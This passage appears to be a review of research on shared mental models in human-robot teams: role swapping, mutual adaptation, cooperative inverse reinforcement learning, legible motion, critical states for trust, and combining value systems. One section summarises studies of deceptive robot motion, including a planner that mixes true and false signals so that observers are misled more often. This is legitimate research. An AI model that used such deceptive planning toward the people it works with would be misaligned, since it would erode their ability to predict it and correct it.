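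Reviews usually separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the team. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) adds knowledge of the equipment, which in a human-AI team includes how the AI works. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) connects these mental models to values, on the grounds that people find it easier to predict a system whose values mirror their own. The models do not have to overlap completely. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that teammates can know different things, and even disagree, if they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. A nurse needs to know that the robot cannot open fire doors, but not how its motors work.

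Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they watch people work, interview them, give them questionnaires, record traces such as eye movements, or ask them to map how the main concepts in a task relate. These concept maps are the most common method, and researchers can score how similar two teammates' maps are. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes research in which teammates with more similar maps made fewer errors and better anticipated what information others needed.

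All these methods have weaknesses. Researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and their questions can change a person's mental model. Asking how trustworthy an AI is, for example, may make the person more sceptical of it. Results also depend on the method. A 2010 meta-analysis, summarised on UC San Diego's *shared mental model* page, found that the link between similar mental models and team performance was stronger with some types of measure than with others. The 2022 review concludes that researchers still lack an effective measure for teams of people and AI systems.

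It is also unclear what such teams should agree on. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* states that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". A nurse and a robot can share the goal of a well-run ward but still block each other at a door when the nurse is finishing a drug round and the robot is delivering linen.

### Swapping roles

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, make the problem manageable by focusing on who should do what, and when. They represent the robot's mental model as a Markov decision process. The policy describes the robot's own role, and the transition probabilities describe what the robot expects the person to do, because the person's next move is the only uncertainty in the model.

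Human teams often train by swapping jobs, which is called cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah turned this into an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. The person and the robot practise in their normal roles. The robot counts how the person responds in each situation and updates its transition probabilities.
2. They swap roles. Each time the person chooses an action in the robot's role, the program adds a fixed amount to the robot's reward for that action in that situation. The robot plays the person's role by drawing actions from its transition probabilities.
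3. The program calculates a new policy from the updated probabilities and rewards.

In the first step, the robot learns what the person will do, and in the second, it learns what the person would like it to do. The person also gets some experience of the robot's job.

Nikolaidis and Shah measured the result in two ways. For similarity, they asked participants after training which action the robot should take at each stage, and calculated the share of these actions that matched the robot's policy. For convergence, they used the entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the robot is about the person's next move:

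H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · log T(s, π(s), s′)

Here π(s) is the action the person wants from the robot in state s, T is the probability of moving from s to s′ after that action, and μ(s) is how often state s occurs in the long run. H is zero if the robot can always tell what the person will do, and one bit if there are always two equally likely next moves.

The experiment had 36 participants recruited from MIT. Each participant placed screws in three positions, and an industrial robot called Abbie drilled them. Some people wanted Abbie to drill each screw as soon as it was placed, while others preferred to place them all first. The researchers asked about this preference in advance and started Abbie with a policy that clearly differed from it. One group then cross-trained with a virtual Abbie. The other group trained it by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad, and a standard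 reinforcement learning algorithm used the ratings as rewards. Finally, everyone did the task with the real robot.

| Measure | Cross-training | Rating actions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of mental models | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| "Abbie performed her role exactly according to my preference" (1–5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| Time both were moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
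| Time the robot waited | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. The times come from the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. Nikolaidis and Shah say that cross-training reduced waiting time by 41%, but on these averages the reduction is 29%, and 41% is how much longer the other group waited than the cross-trained one. Abbie's uncertainty also fell further with cross-training, in a comparison that left out eight people whose preferences changed during training.

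The experiment does not show that swapping roles caused the improvement. A person who takes over the robot's job shows it exactly what to do, which gives it much more information than a rating. A robot that learned from demonstrations alone might have done just as well. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they and Abbie were working towards mutually agreed goals, despite Abbie's better grasp of the plan.

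### When should the robot give way?

Cross-training moves the robot towards the person's preference, even if another way of doing the task would work better. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forwards. A person who doesn't know this may try to turn the table the other way. If the two push in different directions, the table does not move.

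In the model, the robot and the person each follow a "mode", here a direction of turning. When the two modes conflict, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, which measures the person's adaptability. The robot does not know α, so it starts by giving five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) equal probability and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, taking into account what it might learn from them.

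Suppose the person has seen which way the robot is turning and still turns the other way, which has probability 1 − α. By Bayes' rule, and ignoring a small allowance for random actions, the robot's probabilities for the five possible values of α become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Its average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. The robot soon gives way to a person like this, but keeps leading one who seems willing to follow.

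The model assumes that people respond to the last three steps. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers tried a memory of only one step, and in 23% of cases the two sides kept switching back and forth, like pedestrians who step the same way in a narrow street.

In the main experiment, 69 online participants pressed buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The researchers started the table slightly turned in the worse direction to encourage people to prefer it, and included only those who initially did. With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants changed to the better direction, compared with 26% of those who cross-trained. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to change, but participants found it less trustworthy than the adaptive one.

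Two follow-up experiments tested whether people become more willing to adapt. In the first, 43 people repeated the task. The share who followed the robot rose from 47% to 53%, which was not significant, and just 13% of those who had refused to adapt the first time switched. In the second, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt while carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, while those who had adapted split evenly. Some participants said they refused in the hallway because the robot had given way before.

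The robot can lead only because its designers have told it which outcome is better. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explicitly assumes that both players receive the same rewards, but that the robot knows them all from the start while the person has to discover them. This is reasonable when the rewards depend on where a sensor points, but much less so when they depend on whether a nurse should care more about speed or quiet. The table-carrying robot also never tells the person about its sensor, although one sentence about it might have settled the disagreement.

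### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that only the person knows the rewards. In this game, introduced in 2016, a person and a robot act in a shared world and observe each other's actions. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The robot doesn't know θ, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these as it watches the person act.

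Sharing a reward is different from copying a desire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a robot that notices a person wants coffee should help the person get some rather than come to want coffee itself.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why this can be a mistake. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

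If θ is 0.49, the person likes staples very slightly more and, acting alone, would make two staples. If the robot assumes that people act this way, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. With no other information, its average estimate of θ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person had made one of each, the robot would infer that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
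|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 at first, the person gains 4.10 later. Making staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each always leads to 51, so the person should teach the robot by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Expecting this does not change the robot's best response, because the average θ in that range is still 0.5. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy alone.

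Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid where some areas are worth more than others. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is. A teaching demonstrator visits the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, robots made better decisions after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones, whether the rewards depended on three features or ten. A program gave all the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

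They also prove that the best joint strategy needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. But this strategy requires perfect advance coordination between the person and the robot, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, allow the partner to make imperfect choices. They show that a learning agent can infer the reward efficiently when its own behaviour strongly affects what happens next. For example, a robot that changes a nurse's options can learn from how the nurse responds to each change.

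### One commander and three scouts

Yuan and colleagues tested two-way alignment with people. In their Scout Exploration Game, a human commander works with three robot scouts that must cross a 20-by-20-tile map, most of it hidden at first. The scouts have four goals besides arriving safely: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. The game gives the commander one of seven sets of weights for these goals. Four sets have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except collecting resources. The scouts do not see the weights and start by assuming each is 0.25.

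In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. After a rejection, it chooses a new route using its updated estimate, without asking again, so the commander cannot dictate the scouts' routes.

The scouts' estimate of the commander's weights should move towards the true weights. The commander's estimate of the scouts' beliefs should follow what the scouts actually believe, even while those beliefs are still wrong.

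The scouts first learn from the literal meaning of each answer. They apply the Boltzmann model to the commander's choice between accepting and rejecting a route:

P(accept) = exp(β·θ·f) / [exp(β·θ·f) + exp(β·θ·f′)]

Here θ is the list of weights, and f and f′ measure how far the team would achieve each goal with and without the proposed route. After each answer, the scouts adjust their estimate to make that answer more likely. In an invented example, a route would score 0.8 for time and 0.2 for devices, the alternatives would score 0.4 and 0.8, and scores for the other goals would be the same either way. If β is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, a rejection lowers the weight on time from 25% to about 21% and raises the weight on devices to about 30%.

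Next, the scouts consider the pragmatic meaning, which depends on what the commander could have said instead. Someone who says they like warm coffee probably doesn't like it hot, or they would have said so. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the scouts assume that a helpful commander tends to pick the combination that will move the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. They compare the answers they received with the alternatives and adjust their estimate further in the direction of the difference. They don't know the true weights, so they use their estimate from the literal step instead.

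In Yuan and colleagues' system, the scouts propose the plan that seems best to them. If all three routes avoid suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see the mistake. A scout could learn fastest by proposing the route it is least sure about, but Yuan and colleagues avoid this because such proposals can make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they currently believe. The system explains its proposals by filling in templates, which it chooses according to how satisfied the commander was with earlier explanations. It shortens messages it has given before.

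The final analysis covered 135 students, 45 in each of three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason for each route, for example that it was among the best for saving time. The third got fuller explanations, which included a route's drawbacks and how the scouts' estimates were changing. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups.

Yuan and colleagues measured alignment with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two sets of weights rank the goals. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

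| Group | Scouts' ranking compared with the true one | When the commander's picture of the scouts settled | Average game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | Did not improve | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 75% of the way through | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 50% of the way through | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts' estimates settled within the first quarter of the game. Games averaged about 16 rounds, so this took around four rounds, or a dozen yes-or-no answers. The groups already differed significantly by then, and the two groups with explanations stayed ahead until the end.

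Full explanations did not help the scouts learn significantly more than brief ones, but they did give commanders a more accurate picture of what the scouts believed. So an explanation can improve people's feedback without giving them the best understanding of the robots. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may not have helped the scouts learn more because commanders were too busy with the map and the three scouts to use it, or because the eight possible answers were too few to express what commanders had learned from it. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

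The word "aligned" overstates these results. Four goals make six pairs, and, ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.5 means 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure also ignores the size of the weights, so a scout that estimates the weight of time at 30% instead of 70% can still get a perfect score if it ranks the goals correctly. The researchers excluded 13 people because their alignment results were outliers, which could make the results look more consistent than they were. They also asked commanders every two rounds what the scouts believed, which may have made the commanders think about the scouts' beliefs more than they otherwise would have.

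Even so, the difference between the groups is good evidence that explanations helped. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so they probably learned more from the people who read explanations because those people gave more useful answers.

### Teaching a robot whose beliefs are hidden

To teach a robot well, a person needs to know what it already believes. Earlier models of teaching in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, including the one by Fisac and colleagues, assume that the person can tell. Yuan's experiment suggests that people often cannot, especially when the robots don't give explanations. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead models the person as estimating the robot's belief from its actions.

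A particle filter, a standard method for tracking something that cannot be observed directly, estimates the robot's belief. It starts with 100 guesses about that belief and updates each one as the robot would update its own belief. It then weights the guesses by how well they predict the robot's next action, and draws a new set in which the better guesses appear more often. For example, if a ward robot keeps choosing the fast route, most of the guesses will soon be that it believes the nurse values speed. The person can then choose actions that correct that belief.

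Li and colleagues tested this in two simulated worlds. In ChefWorld, the robot has to infer which dish a person is making and help choose the ingredients. In GridWorld, the two move around a grid where some points bring rewards or penalties, depending on the person's preferences. The researchers compared their method with three others. One assumes that the person is perfectly rational, another allows for noisy choices but ignores the person's uncertainty about the robot's belief, and the third learns how people behave without an explicit model of them. The new method came closest to the person's true preferences in both worlds, and it earned the highest rewards in the larger versions of ChefWorld.

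However, all the people in these experiments were simulated. Their behavior also varied somewhat by method, because only some methods let the simulated person take the robot's actions into account. And when the robot chooses its own actions, the algorithm still assumes that the person knows its belief, which is the assumption Li and colleagues set out to remove. The results therefore show mainly that a better-informed teacher helps, not that real people would track a robot's beliefs this way.

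Another experiment varied how rational the simulated person was, using the coefficient β. At β = 0.5, the person acted too randomly, and the person and the robot never agreed on what the robot believed. They agreed after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot learned the person's true preferences less well at β = 10 than at β = 5. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach the robot.

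A person can therefore know accurately what a robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the person. In Yuan's terms, the commander's estimate would match the scouts' estimate, but neither would match the true weights. A nurse is better off knowing about the robot's mistake, but somebody still has to correct it.

### When neither side has the full picture

All these methods assume that one side starts with the right answer. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*. In their proposal, the person and the robot each start with some of the facts. A conversation begins when the person interrupts, or when the robot sees the person do something unexpected and asks why. A language model then identifies which side is missing a fact. The robot either updates its plan or tells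 the person the missing fact, which the person repeats back to confirm they understood. The process ends when each side can predict the other's behaviour well enough.

A nurse might send a robot to the basement without knowing that the lift is broken, while the robot does not know that the patient in room six has just fallen asleep. They can solve both problems by exchanging facts. Moorman and colleagues plan to test the system with people preparing a dinner party, and to measure alignment by how many facts would have to change for the two sides to match. The planned study covers only cases where each side's knowledge is correct but incomplete. A nurse who wants quiet and a robot's owner who wants speed may still disagree after sharing every fact.

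Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, studied two teams and their own work with AI agents. They describe a cycle in which people build a shared understanding, act on it, drift away from it and have to rebuild it. A plan can stay in a shared folder after the team has stopped believing in it, so giving everyone the same documents is not enough to maintain that understanding. An agent that reads the plan may then work towards a goal that nobody has any more. Lindley and colleagues also cite evidence that language models do less than people to check that they have understood, and tend to presume common ground. They present their cases as illustrations and have not yet tested the framework.

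Drift is a problem for most of the methods above because they treat the person's goals as fixed. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, θ never changes, and Yuan's commanders kept the same weights for a whole game. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that a robot's uncertainty about a person's next move could help it notice changes in the person's behaviour, or mistakes. Among the people who cross-trained with Abbie, this uncertainty differed significantly between those who changed their preference and those who did not. The measure could not distinguish a change from a mistake, so the robot would still have to ask.

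## Robots that make their goals readable

In the scout game, commanders gave more useful answers when the robots explained their routes in words. A robot's movements also reveal something about its goals. To make that information dependable, some roboticists plan the robot's behaviour around what an observer will conclude from it. A nurse who misreads what a robot is trying to do cannot correct it in time or judge when to leave it alone.

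### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, friends who opened your diary would expect your usual scrawl, so the handwriting would be predictable, but they might not be able to read it.

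Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both ideas into formulas. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent efficiency by a cost C, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path is the cheapest one. For legibility, they model an observer who has watched the robot move from its start S to its current position Q and judges how likely each goal G is:

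P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and V_G(x) is the lowest cost of getting from x to G. The more a path detours on the way to a goal, the less likely that goal becomes. This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with the roles reversed, since here the person infers the robot's goal.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* along the path:

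legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, for example f(t) = T − t for a movement that lasts T seconds, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart on a bedside table, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm back, opposite the midpoint between them. The robot is fetching the cup on the right. In this invented example, every 5 cm of path costs 1, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. The hand can go straight to the cup or swing out to the right first:

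| Distance forward | Direct path: distance to the right | Probability of right cup | Bent path: distance to the right | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.5 cm | 58% | 10 cm | 77% |
| 20 cm | 5 cm | 71% | 15 cm | 91% |
| 30 cm | 7.5 cm | 88% | 15 cm | 96% |

If the three points have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the direct path scores 0.67 for legibility and the bent path 0.85.

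The second row shows that the bend helps by making the left cup seem a less likely goal. After 20 cm, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right cup on either path, but its distance from the left cup is 25 cm on the direct path and 32 cm on the bent one.

The bent path is about 5 cm longer, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only about a third as likely as the direct one. Legibility and predictability conflict here, but they conflict less when the cups are further apart, because the direct path is then less ambiguous. With three cups in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest another cup.

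Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot did the same as a result of maximising the score, without being programmed to exaggerate.

### What observers made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the real one matched it on a seven-point scale. They rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards fast, correct guesses, the legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while random guessing would get about 2.5.

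These results support the distinction, but both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in the scores. The difference in expectations was clear for the dot and absent for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa report that it also held for the human, but they print a p-value of 0.28, which is not significant and may be a misprint.

HERB's result points to a weakness in the method. The planner needs a single cost function to represent what observers expect, but when the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought the robot's hand was too big to pass the other object, for example, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time.

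The model also fails when the robot exaggerates too much. With the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa use for two goals, the score keeps rising however far the hand swings out, but real observers would eventually decide that the robot was broken or doing something else. The researchers therefore capped the cost of the path at a limit β and tested seven paths on 297 people. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who watched the path for β = 320 were significantly more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object than those who watched the path for β = 40.

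Newer systems try to control how much a robot exaggerates its motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a learned motion generator with an adjustable legibility score. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier generator for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and needing manual tuning. The observer's position matters too. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier planners assumed an observer who could see everything, while a real person watches from one place and may miss the bend in the robot's path.

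*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) studied people working with a robot rather than watching one on video. It found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion, and that motion planned without regard to the observer could harm coordination.

### Which goal does the person need to know?

A nurse who meets a robot in a corridor can usually see where it is going. What the nurse needs to know is on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot:

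| What the robot signalled | Time between a clear pass and the closest approach | Rated competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

A pass counted as clear once the person and the robot would stay at least 80 cm apart if both kept their speed and direction. Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. Passes still became clear earlier with the two adaptive robots than with the robot without signals, but people's ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly.

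I am less sure that this shows better understanding. The robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, which may partly explain the smoother walking. A robot that moves aside early clears the way even if the pedestrian infers nothing from the movement. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could tell quickly where the robot was heading, the answers did not differ significantly between versions.

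In shared control, a robot has no goal of its own but helps a user reach one that it has to guess. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's movements reveal which goal it has inferred, and that the amount of control it takes signals how confident it is. The user could then spot a wrong guess before the robot acted on it for long.

Robots driven by language models can also talk. In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people liked a robot that gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Compared with a scripted version, the language model raised perceived confidence from 4.4 to 5.6 but made no significant difference to usability, and some people complained of delays and inappropriate answers. These measures do not show whether people could infer the robot's goal. Language can also help a robot infer a person's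 goal. In simulations for *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a system that asked roughly two questions per interaction made three or four wrong guesses, compared with about 13 for a small language model alone.

### Teaching a whole objective by example

A nurse who knows that a robot's goal is the right-hand cup still can't predict how it will behave tomorrow, because that depends on its reward function. Most of a robot's actions reveal little about that function. For example, a ward robot drives fast through an empty corridor at noon whether or not its reward function penalizes noise. What it does at midnight, with a painkiller to deliver and patients asleep, reveals much more about how it weighs fast delivery against quiet.

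In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) have the robot itself choose the situations in which to show a person its behaviour. The robot models a person who starts with some belief about the weights in the robot's reward function and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each example. It searches a large set of possible situations for the one in which its best behaviour would most increase the probability the modelled person assigns to the true weights. It adds that example and repeats the search, stopping after ten examples or when no other would help.

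The result depends on how the person learns. A perfect reasoner would rule out every set of weights for which the observed behaviour was not exactly optimal. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulator, one example was enough to leave such a reasoner with only the true weights. People cannot calculate that precisely, so the researchers also tried models in which an observer keeps a set of weights if its best path is close enough to the observed one. "Close" can mean similar in reward, similar in position on the road, or the same general strategy, such as merging in front of another car. If the path is not close, the observer either rules out the weights or considers them less likely. Reward and position can each be modelled both ways, but strategy either matches or does not and so allows only one version, which makes five models in total.

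To test them, the researchers taught 161 people the driving style of a simulated car that was not overly cautious. In six new traffic situations, participants picked the car's path from four options and stated their confidence. The best model compared positions on the road and eliminated candidates outright. Its examples taught people significantly better than those chosen for a perfect reasoner. However, the researchers used the same answers to pick this model as the best of five and to test it, so luck may account for some of its lead.

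It did not significantly outperform examples from random situations. Judging by the answers, this may be because people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They did worse on merges behind another car than people who had seen neither kind. The same could happen on the ward if a nurse saw only slow night-time deliveries and concluded that the robot would also travel slowly to an emergency.

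Huang and colleagues then made the program cover every driving strategy. Its examples now beat the random ones, but only just (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons). Showing more examples did not by itself improve performance. The need for coverage also suggests that people were not simply inferring weights, as all five models assume they do, and may have been learning habits of the form "in this situation, the car does that".

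### Knowing when to take over

A person who supervises a robot may not need to understand its whole objective. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, concentrate on the few situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. If Q(s, a) is the long-run reward the robot expects after action a in state s, then s is critical when:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > threshold

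In an empty corridor, a slight turn changes little, so the robot's best action is barely better than an average one. If a patient steps out of a doorway, the robot is in a critical state, where braking is far better than any other action. Showing people how the robot acts in critical states should help them refuse to use a robot that makes an obvious mistake and learn when to take control of one they do use. Other researchers use critical states to test a robot's policy.

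In a first study, 72 people saw hand-picked critical states for the video game Pong. Their trust fell sharply when the program made a wrong move in one of these states. Trust did not fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set, though this would mean the program had not learned that the state mattered. This is a serious gap because the robot uses its own estimates to select the states. If it fails to classify a patient in a doorway as an emergency, it will leave that case out, and the nurse will have to notice the omission.

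The main study used two learned driving policies, one trained longer than the other. Sixty people each saw either ten critical states of each policy, ten random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also tended to rate the worse policy lower on trust, but most of these differences were not significant.

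Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states help people calibrate their trust. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that people could tell the two policies apart. Critical states also made people less ready to take control from either policy, including the worse one, and the study had no independent standard for how much trust each deserved. The policies crashed about equally often, the better one once every 700 steps and the other once every 640.

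### The same model can mislead

All these methods assume the robot is trying to inform the person. A planner that can calculate what an observer will believe can also choose a path that misleads the observer. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, keep the formula for inferring goals but minimise the probability of the true goal instead of maximising it. When there are two cups, the robot's hand bends towards the wrong one and turns to the intended one at the end. The planner can also make both goals seem equally likely to the observer for as long as possible. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the same observer model to plan legible or illegible motion for several observers.

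Deceptive paths misled people who watched videos of a dot and of a real robot arm. Twelve people also played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. They trusted the robot significantly less after it tricked them, but only seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. Three of the others thought its arm had to move that way, which suggests that people may not recognise deception even after seeing it.

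Designers can use calculations of deception to check whether a robot's ordinary movements mislead people by accident. These calculations offer less protection against a robot whose planner aims to mislead. In a final experiment, 51 people watched a dot move in six rounds and guessed its goal halfway through each. A robot that always signalled the wrong goal fooled everybody in the first round, but people then began to recognise the deception. Another robot gave a false signal first and then mixed true and false signals at random. It misled people significantly more often over the six rounds than the first robot did, because its true signals kept them believing it.

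## Whose values? Eliciting, learning and combining value systems

A nurse who can read a robot's goals may find that they reflect somebody else's priorities. Patients, nurses and managers on the same ward weigh speed against quiet differently, but the methods for choosing norms need a single agreed value system as input. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) follows Enrico Liscio and colleagues in dividing the work of producing that system into three tasks: identifying the values that matter in a setting, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the individual value systems into one for the group.

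### From a word to something a program can check

Eliciting, learning and combining values all require a way to represent them. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents each value as a taxonomy, with an abstract concept at the top, narrower concepts below it and, at the bottom, properties that a program can check. Each node can have an importance, which in the paper's example runs from −1 for something a person opposes to 1 for something they strongly support. Few people would rate every node, so a program fills the gaps by making each concept's importance the average of the importances directly below it.

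One example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. Its first users, a community of single mothers, understood fairness as balanced give and take. A program could check this by comparing how often a member asks for help with how often others choose her to give it. But a member who keeps volunteering and never gets chosen would then lose the right to ask, so the value taxonomy gains another property that counts offers instead. A community that supports older people had no use for either property, because older people mostly ask for help. For this community, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The two communities can use the same taxonomy but assign different importances to its properties, with the second assigning 0 to both give-and-take properties and 0.9 to the even workload.

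To score a community, Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's importance by how well the community satisfies it, then average over the properties. If offers have importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and workload has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. This average leaves out a third property, which has zero importance. Including it would lower the score to 0.32, even though the community is the same. Dividing by the total importance instead of the number of properties would give 0.63 in both cases.

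The example also contains a more revealing error: the formula for balanced give and take is reversed. It requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with the ratio, so the members who request the most relative to what they offer satisfy it best. The property is correct elsewhere in the paper. But Osman and d'Inverno expect users to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to write the properties, so a user who had approved "balanced give and take" would probably never see the mistake.

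### Asking people what they value

General surveys such as the European Values Study, which Serramia and colleagues used to recommend laws, cover the values their designers had in mind. Liscio and colleagues' method, Axies, combines human judgement with language processing to identify the values specific to one context. Osman and d'Inverno object that such methods usually produce labels like "fairness" without specifying what they mean concretely.

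It may be easier to ask people about choices than about values. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) point out that thinking about values takes a lot of effort and that priorities depend on context. Somebody who usually puts freedom before safety may do the opposite in a pandemic. One of their sources is a 2020 consultation in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policy options. Lera-Leri and colleagues use the data to estimate each resident's value system. The estimate also depends on a judgement about which values each option serves, and residents may disagree about that too.

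### Learning values from behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that learns the meanings of values from experts and each agent's weights from its behaviour. The method assumes that members of a society roughly agree on the meanings but that the weights differ between agents.

To learn a meaning, the program needs experts who compare pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For one value at a time, they say how much better trajectory τ is than trajectory τ′:

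y = exp(A(τ)) / [exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))]

Here A(τ) measures how well trajectory τ serves the value. If the two trajectories serve it equally well, y is 0.5, and if τ scores one point higher, y is 0.73. A neural network scores each action in each state and adds up the scores along a trajectory. Training adjusts these scores until the network's predictions of y match the experts' answers.

The experts must give degrees because a ranking is not enough when values compete. Suppose a route through a city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, and so takes the highway even though it is slower. An observer could infer little about the driver's weights from that one trip, since anyone who weighs efficiency less than about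 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability would also take the highway.

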